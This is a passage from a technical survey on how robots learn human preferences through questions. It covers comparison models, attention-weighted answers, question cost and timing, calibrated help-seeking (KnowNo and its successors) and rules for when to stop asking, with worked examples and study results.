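P(q = ξ_A | Q, w, β) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(ξ_A) − φₗ(ξ_B)))]

Here βₗ is how strongly feature l influences the answer to this question. If βₗ = 0, the person chooses as if the feature didn't exist. If every βₗ is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

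Suppose a careful owner watches plans a and b on a small screen, where the arm's speed is obvious but its distance from the laptop isn't. This owner cares only about clearance and can't judge it, so they pick at random. Say they answer "a" once and "b" once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two answers cancel and the belief in "careful" returns to 0.5. A robot that knows the owner can see only speed would set β = (0, 1) and calculate

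(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.018 × 0.982) = 0.934

A hurried owner can see speed and would almost never pick the slow plan, "a", so that answer is strong evidence that the owner is careful. The answer "b" is only weak evidence that the owner is hurried. The robot can learn from the same two answers if it knows what the owner was paying attention to.

The assumption about attention also mattered with real people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people gave demonstrations after the robot named a feature. These demonstrations improved the learned reward when Merker and colleagues assumed that people had attended mainly to that feature, but made it worse by 0.017 when the researchers assumed equal attention to every feature.

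### Telling people what to look at

A robot usually can't see what someone is paying attention to, but it can tell them what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first identifies which features were covered badly by the demonstrations it was given, then uses that to choose comparisons and explain them.

The diagnosis comes from the earlier paper, in which the robot looked for features that varied unusually widely between demonstrations. What counts as wide variation depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated teachers who controlled each feature and teachers who ignored it, and recorded how much it varied in each case. The robot considers every set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the variation it observed. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, which is one reason to have a language model remove irrelevant features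 first.

The robot then edits the belief it formed from the demonstrations, which it approximates with a multidimensional bell curve:

| Features | What happens to the belief about their weights |
|---|---|
| Covered well | The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations |
| Covered badly | The robot discards what it learned and makes the belief flat |
| Irrelevant | The robot concentrates the belief near zero, more tightly if more of the language model's ten judgements were "irrelevant" |

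Discarding evidence helps here because the evidence is misleading. If a teacher forgot about the laptop, a standard learner may start with a fairly high probability that the laptop doesn't matter, and it has to use its first questions to correct that. Discarding the evidence leaves most of the uncertainty in the neglected features, so a learner using ordinary information gain picks pairs of trajectories that differ in those features.

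Before asking its questions, the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and adds, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." It then sets βₗ to zero for every feature it didn't name. Under this model, the robot would learn nothing from a person's choice between two trajectories that match on every feature it named.

#### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method with a simulated arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractions. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations and ignored one or two of the relevant features. Varying which ones it ignored made 20 cases across the two scenes.

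On average, the edited belief led to 13.0% more reward than standard active preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8% after four questions, came when the teacher had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Editing only the beliefs about irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain probably came from discarding the misleading evidence.

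The diagnosis was sometimes wrong. When it flagged a feature that the demonstrations had covered well, such as the cup's height above the table, the robot threw away good information and needed several answers to make up for the loss.

Merker and colleagues also used the method to choose paths for a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat than the new method did, even after ten questions.

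#### Results with people

Twelve people then compared pairs of simulated trajectories for the coffee task, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. Everyone did this four times, once for each combination of having or not having the edited belief and the explanation. The table shows the p-value for each effect.

| Measure | Edited belief | Explanation |
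|---|---|---|
| Quality of the learned reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Questions were easy to answer | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| Purpose of the questions was clear | 0.382 | 0.026 |
| Questions covered what mattered | 0.323 | 0.113 |
| Workload | 0.985 | 0.002 |

The edited belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and using both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The explanation also lowered the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But people's rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

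The experimenters gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so these results show what the method can do when the diagnosis is right. They also used a simulated teacher to supply the demonstrations and told participants which four objectives to pursue. In a home, the robot might name the wrong feature. The owner would then focus on that feature instead of the one the robot had misunderstood, and the robot would treat their answers as containing no information about the misunderstood feature.

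#### What focused answers leave out

In the simulations, explanations also had a side effect when the teacher had neglected only one feature. They helped during the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. If someone is told to judge two trajectories only by their distance from the laptop, their answer doesn't show how much speed they would give up for more distance, so the comparison works much like a feature query.

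The robot's limit on the size of the weights made the problem worse. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.8, the other weights together can have a length of at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Focused answers therefore raised the named weight and shrank the others, with no new evidence about the right balance. When the teacher had neglected two features, the explanations neither helped nor hurt much.

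Some participants noticed the same difficulty. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest, and another liked doing the balancing themselves. In the earlier study with demonstrations, Merker and colleagues found that features the robot hadn't named varied more after an explanation, which suggests that people paid less attention to them. A possible remedy is to name the neglected feature in the first few questions and then ask people to consider everything, but nobody has tested when to switch or whether the change would confuse people.

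### Features the robot doesn't measure

The attention model still assumes that the robot measures everything the person cares about. Suppose a hurried owner also hates noise, and plan b makes the arm's motor whine. For this owner, plan b is worth 4 for its speed minus 6 for its noise, or −2, while the quiet plan a is worth 0, so the owner picks plan a 88.1% of the time. Because the robot doesn't measure noise, a single choice of plan a makes it 98.2% sure that the owner is careful. Further questions about the two plans would usually make it more certain. If someone then fitted a quieter motor, the robot would keep taking the wide, slow path even though the owner would now prefer the fast one.

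A new round of questions could reveal the problem. With the quiet motor, the owner would pick b 98.2% of the time. The robot would treat this as the opposite answer to a question it had already asked, one that a careful owner would give only about one time in 55. Merker and colleagues mention earlier methods in which a robot checks how well its possible reward functions explain a person's behavior and flags whatever they can't explain. But contradictory answers could also mean that the owner has changed their mind or isn't paying attention, so such a check can show that something is wrong with the model but not what.

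A feature can also have the right name but measure the wrong thing. The knife-carrying robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so its gripper could pass near the edge of the stove and still score well, although a person watching would say it was too close.

### Several teachers, and answers shaped by the question

A household robot may get answers from several people and treat them as one owner. If a careful person and a hurried person share the mug robot, the careful one answers {a, b} six times and the hurried one four times, and both always pick their favourite, the robot assigns a 99.97% probability to its owner being careful. With five answers each, that probability would return to 50%, as if a single owner had answered at random. Keeping a separate belief for each person avoids this, but the robot then has to identify who is answering, and it learns about each person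 from fewer questions.

Even one person's answers may depend on the other options they see. When a question has three or more options, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model fixes the odds between any two of them:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(R(a) − R(b))

Adding a third option can't change this ratio. But an owner who likes compromises tends to take the middle option. They pick c from plans a, b and c, but pick a when b is replaced by a path even wider and slower than a. The robot would take the second answer as evidence that the owner is careful, although it came from the options offered.

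The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If a robot shows which answer it expects, as Cakmak and Thomaz suggested, it may encourage the teacher to agree. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, a news article, describes an experiment on witnesses' memories in which the questioner mentioned objects that hadn't been in the scene. These false details made witnesses' recall 40% less accurate when a person asked the questions, but had no effect when a small humanoid robot used the same script.

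That result is encouraging, but it is about memory of a scene. An owner who has never thought about how close a mug should pass to a laptop has no memory to rely on, and may form a preference while looking at the options. Merker and colleagues' explanations could have a similar influence, because a robot that asks people to focus on the laptop may lead them to give it more weight than they otherwise would. Their study couldn't detect this because participants had been told what to want.

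### Helping people give better answers

Better answer models and better questions can both help with these problems. For instance, with the "about equal" option, people don't have to guess when they can't tell two trajectories apart.

#### Context and wording

People may also answer wrongly because they don't know what the robot knows. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) studied whether people answer more accurately when a question includes extra information. A robot could describe its surroundings, give its best guess, or say how sure it is. The effect of this information is easiest to evaluate when a question has a correct answer, such as which room the robot is in. When a question is about preferences, a best guess might help someone understand it, but could also lead them towards the robot's answer.

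The wording of a question matters too. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh looked for attributes that people recall easily. They asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. Text and colour usually ranked first, and size ranked last for every type of object. Shape ranked first for stuffed toys, which had no text.

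The robot uses these rankings only to break ties between equally informative questions, so it never chooses an easier but less informative question. Suppose there are four cups, each with a different colour and a different word on it, and two are large and two are small. Asking about colour or text would provide 2 bits, enough to identify the cup, while asking about size would provide 1 bit. The robot asks about colour because people ranked colour above text for cups.

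Terashima and colleagues compared this rule with two ways of having a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images) write the question. The table shows how often the system then found the right object and how people ranked the three questions for ease of answering (1 is easiest).

| How the robot chose its question | Right object | Average rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, then ease of recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |
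| Model picks one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Model writes any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |

When the model had to pick one attribute, its questions were easier to answer than its unrestricted ones, but they led to the right object less often. Short, simple questions are therefore not necessarily useful. The test covered only the first question in each conversation, and the researchers chose scenes in which one good question was enough. It was also about which object someone wanted, which is much easier to put into words than a trade-off between clearance and speed.

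#### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Someone who answers many comparisons may also lose track of what the robot already knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack dishes when putting them away but doesn't know how high to carry them. A question chosen by information gain might show one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them elsewhere. The person would wrongly conclude that the robot still doesn't know to stack them.

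To avoid this, the robot needs a model of what people infer from its questions. It works out the behaviour it would choose under each plausible set of weights, and summarises the features of that behaviour by their means μ and standard deviations σ. It does the same for the trajectories in a question, which gives μ_Q and σ_Q. The model assumes that people expect a question to match what the robot knows:

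P(Q | μ, σ) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

In the example, the robot's best behaviour always stacks the dishes (a distance of 0 from the stack) and carries them at a mean height of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question that shows two trajectories with heights of 0.2 and 0.8, both ending with the dishes stacked, matches the robot's knowledge exactly, so the exponential is 1. If the second trajectory instead leaves the dishes one unit from the stack, the mean and standard deviation of that distance both rise to 0.5, and the exponential drops to e^(−0.5) = 0.61. A person would find the changed question less likely to come from a robot that knows about stacking.

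The robot scores each question by adding its information gain to a multiple of the probability that the person will correctly infer what the robot knows. A robot that used only this probability would show almost identical trajectories as it became more certain, because σ would shrink. In simulation, such a robot learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions, while the combined score worked as well as information gain alone.

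In Habibian and colleagues' simulations, people learned no more about the robot's knowledge from questions chosen by information gain alone than from random questions, although Chao and colleagues had argued that questions reveal a robot's uncertainty. The simulated people followed Habibian and colleagues' own model of inference. This favours the new method, so the tests with real people are more important.

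Ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks by answering eight questions for each method. They found the questions chosen by the combined score easier to answer, more revealing and more focused. Their judgments of what the robot had learned did not differ significantly between methods, though a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

In a second study, ten other people taught the robot to put a cup on a shelf, and the researchers secretly stopped it from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot chose its questions using the combined score, participants recognised that it had learned the shelf but not the cup. When it used information gain alone, they were unsure about everything, including what it had learned correctly.

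Some participants in these studies didn't know how to answer when one trajectory had the right height and the other had the right stacking. Habibian and colleagues had expected them to choose based on which mattered more to them. Such a choice would reveal the trade-off that Merker and colleagues' focused questions leave out, so the comparisons that reveal it may also be the ones people find most confusing. Habibian and colleagues suggest varying one preference at a time when the robot needs information. In an online survey of 50 people, such questions made the robot's knowledge no clearer than questions that varied everything at once, but the survey didn't test whether people's answers were better.

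The second study also let people decide when the robot was ready to stack dishes by itself. The robot had usually learned what they wanted after two to four questions. When it chose questions using the combined score, people typically stopped teaching after about six. When it used information gain alone, they answered all twelve questions and still didn't trust it to do the task, although it had learned their preferences long before.

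## The cost of a question: which kind, when, and when to stop

Some of Habibian and colleagues' participants kept answering questions long after the robot had learned their preferences. A question is worth asking only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the person in time, effort and annoyance. For the mug robot, asking about {a, b} raises the expected reward of its best plan from 2 to 3.93, so the question is worth asking if the burden is less than 1.93 units of reward. Once the person has answered "a", repeating the question can't change the robot's next choice, so it isn't worth even a small burden. The benefit also grows with the number of times the robot uses the answer, so a question that isn't worth an interruption for one cup of coffee may be worth it for a year of them.

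Many robots instead measure the benefit in bits, so they don't have to plan new behaviour for every possible answer. The designer then has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of the owner's time, because the mathematics doesn't determine that number.

### One belief for every kind of answer

A robot can compare kinds of question only if their answers all bear on the same unknown. In reward learning, that is the weights w. Each kind of evidence needs a formula for how likely it is under given weights, and Bayes' rule then multiplies the results:

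b(w | all evidence) ∝ b(w) · P(demonstrations | w) · P(choices | w) · P(corrections | w) · P(feature answers | w)

The next table applies this to the mug. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the owner is careful, then receives one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | How the robot interprets it | New belief in "careful" |
|---|---|---|
| Owner demonstrates plan a | a choice from all three plans | 0.982 |
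| The same, from an owner who struggles to guide the arm | the same, with reliability β = 0.25 | 0.731 |
| Owner picks a over b | a choice from two plans | 0.982 |
| Owner pushes the arm from plan c towards plan a | a choice of a over c | 0.881 |
| Owner names clearance as the main reason for picking a over b | a choice between two features | 0.982 |

If the struggling owner demonstrates plan a and then picks a over b, the belief rises to 0.993. But if the owner overlooked the laptop both times, the robot would count the same mistake twice, because multiplying the two pieces of evidence treats them as independent.

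Each kind of evidence can have its own reliability. In most of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the reliability parameter β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so a given difference in reward counted one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a comparison.

With a shared belief, the robot can weigh the information a question provides against the time it takes. In Cakmak and Thomaz's 2012 experiment, Simon's feature queries took about 17 seconds and its demonstration queries about 31, including the answer. A comparison in which the robot acted out both plans at Simon's speed would also take about 31 seconds. Suppose each second of the owner's time is worth 0.01 bits.

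| Question for the mug owner | Information | Time | Information minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does distance from the laptop matter? | 1 bit | 17 s | 0.83 |
| Do you prefer a or b? | 0.870 bits | 31 s | 0.56 |
| Can you show me? | 0.768 bits | 31 s | 0.46 |
| Can you show me? (owner who struggles with the arm) | 0.111 bits | 31 s | −0.20 |

The feature query does best here because each possible owner cares about only one thing and answers truthfully. The demonstration is worth slightly less than the comparison because the owner sometimes demonstrates plan c, which gives the robot no information. In a real task with many unknown weights, a demonstration can provide far more than one bit, unlike a comparison. Comparisons also take less time if the owner can watch both plans on a screen at high speed.

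### Asking for a reason as well as a choice

Basu and colleagues attached a feature question to every comparison. After choosing between two simulated drives, the person says which feature was most responsible for the preference. With seven driving features, that second answer can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for the choice. If Δφ_f is the difference between the drives in feature f, the model of the answer is

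P(f | Q, w) = exp(β_f w_f |Δφ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β_f wᵢ |Δφᵢ|)

As written, the formula works only if every feature is something the person wants more of. Someone who hates noise has a large negative weight on it, so the formula treats noise as the reason they are least likely to give. Taking the absolute value of each product fixes this, as Basu and colleagues do when they estimate β_f from data.

The robot chose its questions from a set of 7,000, using volume removal. In simulations with 20 different true reward functions, comparisons with reasons did better than comparisons alone on all four measures, including regret in new traffic situations. This held for both perfect users and users who made realistic mistakes.

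A pilot study with a few people examined what realistic mistakes look like. The estimated reliability of their choices was 1.6 when they only compared drives and 5.65 when they also gave reasons. For two drives that differ by one unit of reward, this raises the chance of a correct choice from 83% to 99.6%. People may compare more carefully when they have to explain themselves. But the robot also picked different drives in the two conditions, because asking for reasons is most useful when the drives differ in only a few features, and such drives are probably easier to compare.

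Letting simulated users skip the feature question when they were unsure also helped. In a test with one true reward function, the robot's belief in the right weights after 40 questions rose from 0.012 to 0.016. Oddly, when the robot accounted for possible skips when choosing questions, that belief fell to 0.003, about as low as when it never asked feature questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the model of skipping.

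Ten people then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic situations, they chose the car trained with reasons 74% of the time. They didn't seem to mind the extra work, and most said giving reasons helped them compare the drives. However, 20 comparisons with reasons require up to 40 answers, so the study doesn't show whether using the extra effort for more comparisons would have worked as well.

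### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

DemPref starts with demonstrations, which narrow the belief quickly but roughly, and then refines it with comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced the algorithm in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They measured how many comparisons it took, without any demonstrations, to match one demonstration followed by ten comparisons.

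| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Effect of three demonstrations instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | faster at first |
| Lunar landing | 35 | faster |
| Fetch arm reaching past an obstacle | 20 | slower |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. These demonstrations came from a program designed to maximise the true reward, so a person's first attempt with a real arm might replace fewer. Three demonstrations slowed learning on the Fetch task because good ones were harder to produce there, and several mediocre ones concentrated the robot's estimate in the wrong region. Palan and colleagues recommend starting with one.

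They also found two ways to get more from each later question. One is to ask for a full ranking. In simulations, a robot learned as well from a ranking of three options as from the favourite out of five. This may be because three options can be ranked in six ways, while a choice of favourite out of five has only five possible answers.

The other is to include the person's own demonstration among the options and replace it whenever they prefer another option, much as APRIL keeps its best trajectory so far. This guarantees that every question contains at least one sensible option. It helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, the robot in the driving task learned more from ten such questions than from 25 ordinary ones.

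Fifteen people tried the basic version on a physical Fetch arm. They trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, then watched it in a rearranged scene. They thought the robot did the task better when trained with comparisons, and they preferred that training method (p = 0.02 for each). The robot trained only on demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for its goal because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer to the arm in one of the new scenes.

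But people didn't find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled to steer the arm. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question. Fifteen such waits add up to more than 11 minutes, so counting only the time a person spends answering would miss much of what bothered them.

#### Does the order matter?

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before comparisons. The person chooses what to demonstrate, so a demonstration gives the same amount of information whenever it arrives. But the robot chooses the comparisons, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. This argument is enough to prove the claim for a single comparison, but for several, the proof requires the robot to plan the whole series. A robot that chooses each question greedily can end up with a worse series even if it starts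 with more information.

In simulations on four tasks, the robot received one demonstration either before or after up to 15 comparisons. Demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better, so an owner who would rather answer a few questions before demonstrating the task loses little by doing so.

The argument covers only evidence that the robot doesn't choose. When the robot can request several kinds, the best order may depend on how informative and how costly each kind is. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022), the robot estimates how much information it would get from a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes/no judgement, and picks both the kind of question and its content. Its choice can change as it learns, and designers can give each kind its own cost. Bullard and colleagues' strategies for choosing between label, demonstration and feature queries use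 the same idea for robots that learn to classify things instead of learning a reward.

### When to interrupt the teacher

A good question can still come at a bad time. In a pilot study, Chao and colleagues had the robot Simon make a request after every labelled example, and early data suggested that this disturbed the balance between teacher and learner. Cakmak et al. therefore compared three rules for when to ask.

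In their experiment, 24 people used coloured paper shapes to teach the robot Simon simple concepts. For example, a "house" was any pink triangle on top of any square. Simon kept track of every definition that fitted the examples so far. To choose a question, it looked for an arrangement that fitted some of these definitions but not others, then asked the teacher to create it by swapping one shape.

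| Mode | When Simon asked |
|---|---|
| Passive | never |
| Constant | after every example that the teacher labelled |
| Conditional | after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of possible examples would teach it nothing |
| On request | when the teacher said "do you have any questions?" |

In the passive mode, only six of the 24 teachers taught the concept exactly, because people lost track of which cases they had covered. The three modes with questions did better, and Cakmak et al. found no significant difference in learning among them.

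The modes felt different to the teachers, though. Constant questions gave them the least sense of control. One said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded. Conditional questions seemed random to some teachers, who couldn't see what had triggered them. Two thirds preferred the on-request mode to the conditional one. Some of them admitted forgetting to invite questions, which turned Simon back into a passive learner.

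Teachers answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer of them, contrary to what Cakmak et al. expected. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes had to ask an uninformative question before it could ask a useful one. These uninformative questions were more common in the conditional and on-request modes, and teachers noticed and declined many of them. Cakmak et al. also suggest that people who had led the lesson from the start were reluctant to give up control later.

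These comparisons are imperfect because the passive mode always came first, so people had more practice by the time Simon asked questions. Each mode was also paired with one concept, and some teachers found certain concepts harder than others. The result still suggests that no single schedule suits everyone. On-request questions suit a teacher who knows when the robot might need help, while a beginner may need the robot to ask without being prompted.

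### Robots that decide when to ask for help

Simon's teachers had come to teach, but a robot working in a home may have to interrupt someone, so it needs a reason to ask. Many recent robots decide what to do using language models or vision-language models, which can give wrong answers with high confidence.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model assigned a probability to each of several possible plans, and the robot kept every plan above a threshold. If more than one remained, it asked the person. KnowNo set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts a model's choices using examples with known answers. But it assumed that the robot could carry out whichever plan it picked.

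Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that assumption. Their robot distinguishes between not knowing what the person wants and not being able to do it:

1. Its control policy proposes ten sequences of actions.
2. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words.
3. A vision-language model gives each distinct result a probability of being what the person asked for. It also gives a probability to "none of the above".
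4. The robot keeps every option above the threshold. If a single result remains, it acts. If several options remain, it asks a clarifying question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later learns from what they did.

The threshold comes from 80 practice tasks with known answers. For each task, the researchers find the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any stage, and subtract it from 1. To cover at least 85% of new tasks, they take the 69th smallest of these 80 scores, because 0.85 × 81 rounds up to 69. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. With 0.55 for the left bin, 0.35 for the right bin and 0.10 for "none", it asks which bin the person means. With 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it uses the left bin without asking.

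KnowNo's score used the highest-rated correct option, which ensured that at least one acceptable plan stayed in the set. Yuan and colleagues use the lowest-rated correct option so that all acceptable plans stay. As a result, when an instruction has two reasonable meanings, the robot is more likely to offer both than to guess.

Calibration can make up for an overconfident model, but only by keeping more options, so the robot asks more questions. To limit these extra questions, Yuan and colleagues first have the model list what the person might have meant. If someone asks for a block to go in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the model considers that the person may be left-handed or right-handed. Without this step, if all ten proposed motions happened to use the right-hand hole, the model might choose that hole only because no motion used the other one.

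The next table gives results for a real robot arm putting a cup into one of two bins, in 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. Forewarn is an earlier system that doesn't calibrate the model's judgements.

| System | Clear: success | Ambiguous: success | Ambiguous: wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Calibrated, with clarifying questions | 17 | 13 | 2 |
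| The same, after learning from people's help | 18 | 16 | 4 |

In the remaining five ambiguous trials, the calibrated robot correctly asked for physical help. The drop from eight wrong actions to two is the most useful result, because an unnecessary question is usually easier to correct than a wrong action. However, each cell has only 20 trials, and success in neighbouring rows differs by three trials or fewer.

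The 85% guarantee holds on average over tasks like the practice ones, and only if the descriptions of the predicted results are accurate. It also doesn't account for how much a question inconveniences the owner. The designer sets how often the robot may miss a correct option, and the robot then asks just as often when the owner is asleep upstairs as when the owner is sitting next to it.

#### A threshold that depends on cost

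Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put the price into the decision. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They measure cost in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1, and a wrong repair costs 10 plus the eventual right one. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

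act: 1 · p + 11 · (1 − p) = 11 − 10p

ask: 3 + 0.8 · 1 + 0.15 · (11 − 10p) + 0.05 · 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have the same expected cost when p is about 0.59. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, at an expected cost of 5.4 instead of 7. One that is right 80% of the time should act, at an expected cost of 3 instead of 4.8. If a question costs only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If a question costs 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

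Pathak and Krishna tested whether six open vision-language models, with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, would make this choice sensibly. When an object had slipped from the gripper, camera images gave the models almost no information about the cause. The two models studied in most detail were right about 32% of the time, so they should have asked when a question cost less than about 5.3 and otherwise acted on their own diagnosis. None of the six chose between asking and acting according to the cost. Three asked every time or nearly every time, however high the cost was. Llama asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the cost was low.

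The models' confidence didn't help either. One model's confidence was 50% for every slipped object, and another's was 100%, even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. In several cases, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the start nearly stopped the models from choosing it. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should measure a robot's accuracy on staged failures and calculate the threshold from that, instead of trusting the model's own confidence. They tested small open models and left the strongest systems for later tests.

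Asking a simulated person one question raised accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.81 for the four models with usable data, close to the person's reliability of 0.80. The person's replies used the same words as the list of possible causes. When the replies only implied the cause through an observation, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell to about 0.5 for two of the models. The value of a question depends partly on whether the robot understands the answer, and a robot that takes this for granted when deciding whether to ask will ask too often.

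Sometimes a robot can check its own sensors instead of asking a person. A simple classifier could identify why an object had slipped with 98.6% accuracy from the robot's force sensors, compared with 54.5% from its camera. When Pathak and Krishna gave six models a ten-line summary of the force readings, four did better than always guessing the most common cause. They set the cost of checking a sensor at 0.5. For four of the six models, checking a sensor was better than asking a person once a question cost 6 or more.

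The same calculation doesn't directly apply to preferences. A robot can learn from a force sensor that a mug was heavy, but not how much delay the owner would accept to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

### When to stop

In a failure, the robot asks once and then acts. Preference learning has no such natural end, because another comparison nearly always teaches the robot something. DemPref stops when even its best question would cost more than it is expected to teach:

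stop if max_Q [IG(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

Here c(Q) is the cost of question Q in bits. Bıyık and colleagues suggest it could depend on how long the question takes, how many similar ones the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret.

Suppose every question costs the mug owner 0.5 bits. At the start, {a, b} is worth 0.870 bits, so its score is 0.370 and the robot asks. After the answer "a", the best remaining question is worth only 0.090 bits. Its score is −0.410, so the robot stops and carries the mug along plan a. This is the right decision because only 0.130 bits of uncertainty remain, so even a perfect series of questions would gain less than the 0.5-bit cost of asking one.

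Like information gain, the rule can favour questions about irrelevant features. If the robot were also unsure whether its owner likes having the mug near apples, it would ask, at a cost of 0.5 bits, even if there will never be an apple on the table. A robot that compared costs with expected improvements in behaviour would stop after the first answer.

#### A gap in the proof

Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that their rule, under which the robot stops if and only if the best score is negative, is optimal. One direction of the proof is sound: if some question scores zero or more, asking it is at least as good on average as stopping immediately.

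For the other direction, they consider any series of further questions. Earlier answers can't make a later question more informative on average, so the series provides at most as much information on average as the sum of what each question would provide if the robot asked it now. If every question is currently worth less than its cost, the series is too.

Like the guarantee for greedy information gain, that reasoning holds only for a list of questions fixed in advance. A robot that adapts can pick a different follow-up for each reply, which can make stopping a mistake, as in this small example. Suppose an owner cares about either the height or the speed of the robot's arm, and wants either more of it or less. The four possibilities are equally likely, and each question costs 0.6 bits. The robot can ask which feature matters, and gets a wrong answer 10% of the time. It can also show two motions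 that differ in one feature and ask the owner to pick one. An owner who cares about that feature always picks the motion they prefer, and an owner who doesn't picks at random.

| What the robot does | Expected information | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which feature matters | 0.53 | 0.6 | −0.07 |
| Compares two heights | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| Asks which feature matters, then compares heights whatever the answer | 1.03 | 1.2 | −0.17 |
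| Asks which feature matters, then compares motions that differ in that feature | 1.43 | 1.2 | +0.23 |

No single question is worth its cost, so the robot stops under DemPref's rule. The third row is a fixed list of questions, which isn't worth its cost either, as the proof shows. In the last row, the robot uses the first answer to choose the comparison, which is then worth 0.90 bits instead of 0.50, so it should have kept asking.

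The example relies on comparisons that vary one feature at a time. A comparison that varied both features would provide a full bit of information, and the robot would ask it immediately. The example also mixes two kinds of question, while DemPref uses only comparisons after the demonstrations. But the proof doesn't depend on the kind of question, and a robot that mixes kinds is the most likely to need a low-cost first question to find out what to ask next.

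The rule can therefore make a robot stop too early but, by its own measure, never too late. A designer could reduce the problem by having the robot look two questions ahead whenever it is about to stop, which adds computation only at that point. The robot can skip this check if it is choosing among a limited number of possible reward functions and its remaining uncertainty is already below the cost of one question, as in the mug example.

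Bıyık and colleagues also tested the rule in simulation on four tasks. They assigned a lower cost to comparisons in which the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, assuming people would find these easier to interpret. They set the overall scale of the costs using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. The robot usually stopped close to the point where the total information gained, minus the total cost, was highest. That total came from robots that planned only one question ahead, so the test doesn't show whether a robot that planned further would have found another question worth asking.

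#### Letting the person know

The person also decides when a lesson ends, and may not know what the robot has learned. After the passive lessons with Simon, teachers overestimated how much it had learned, which can lead people to stop too soon. When Simon asked questions, they underestimated how much it had learned and kept teaching after it had learned the concept. As a result, the lessons weren't significantly shorter, although Simon needed fewer examples. Even a perfect stopping rule would have saved these teachers little time unless Simon had also told them it was finished.

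## Choosing comparisons for neural reward models and language models

Most of the methods so far describe a person's preferences with a short vector of weights on known features, so the robot can approximate its belief with sampled vectors. A neural network that scores raw sensor readings or text may have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can sample exactly from a belief over all of them. The learner therefore has to approximate its uncertainty before choosing a question. If the approximation is poor, the questions it chooses may be no better than random ones.

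### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses the same features but doesn't assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It treats the reward as an unknown function and assumes that trajectories with similar features earn similar rewards. Before any questions, the robot's belief about the rewards of any set of trajectories is a multidimensional bell curve. After a comparison, the belief no longer has this shape. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) therefore use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable rewards given the answers and fits a new bell curve around them. The information gain of a question then depends only on the predicted difference between the two rewards, the variance of that difference and how noisy the person's answers are.

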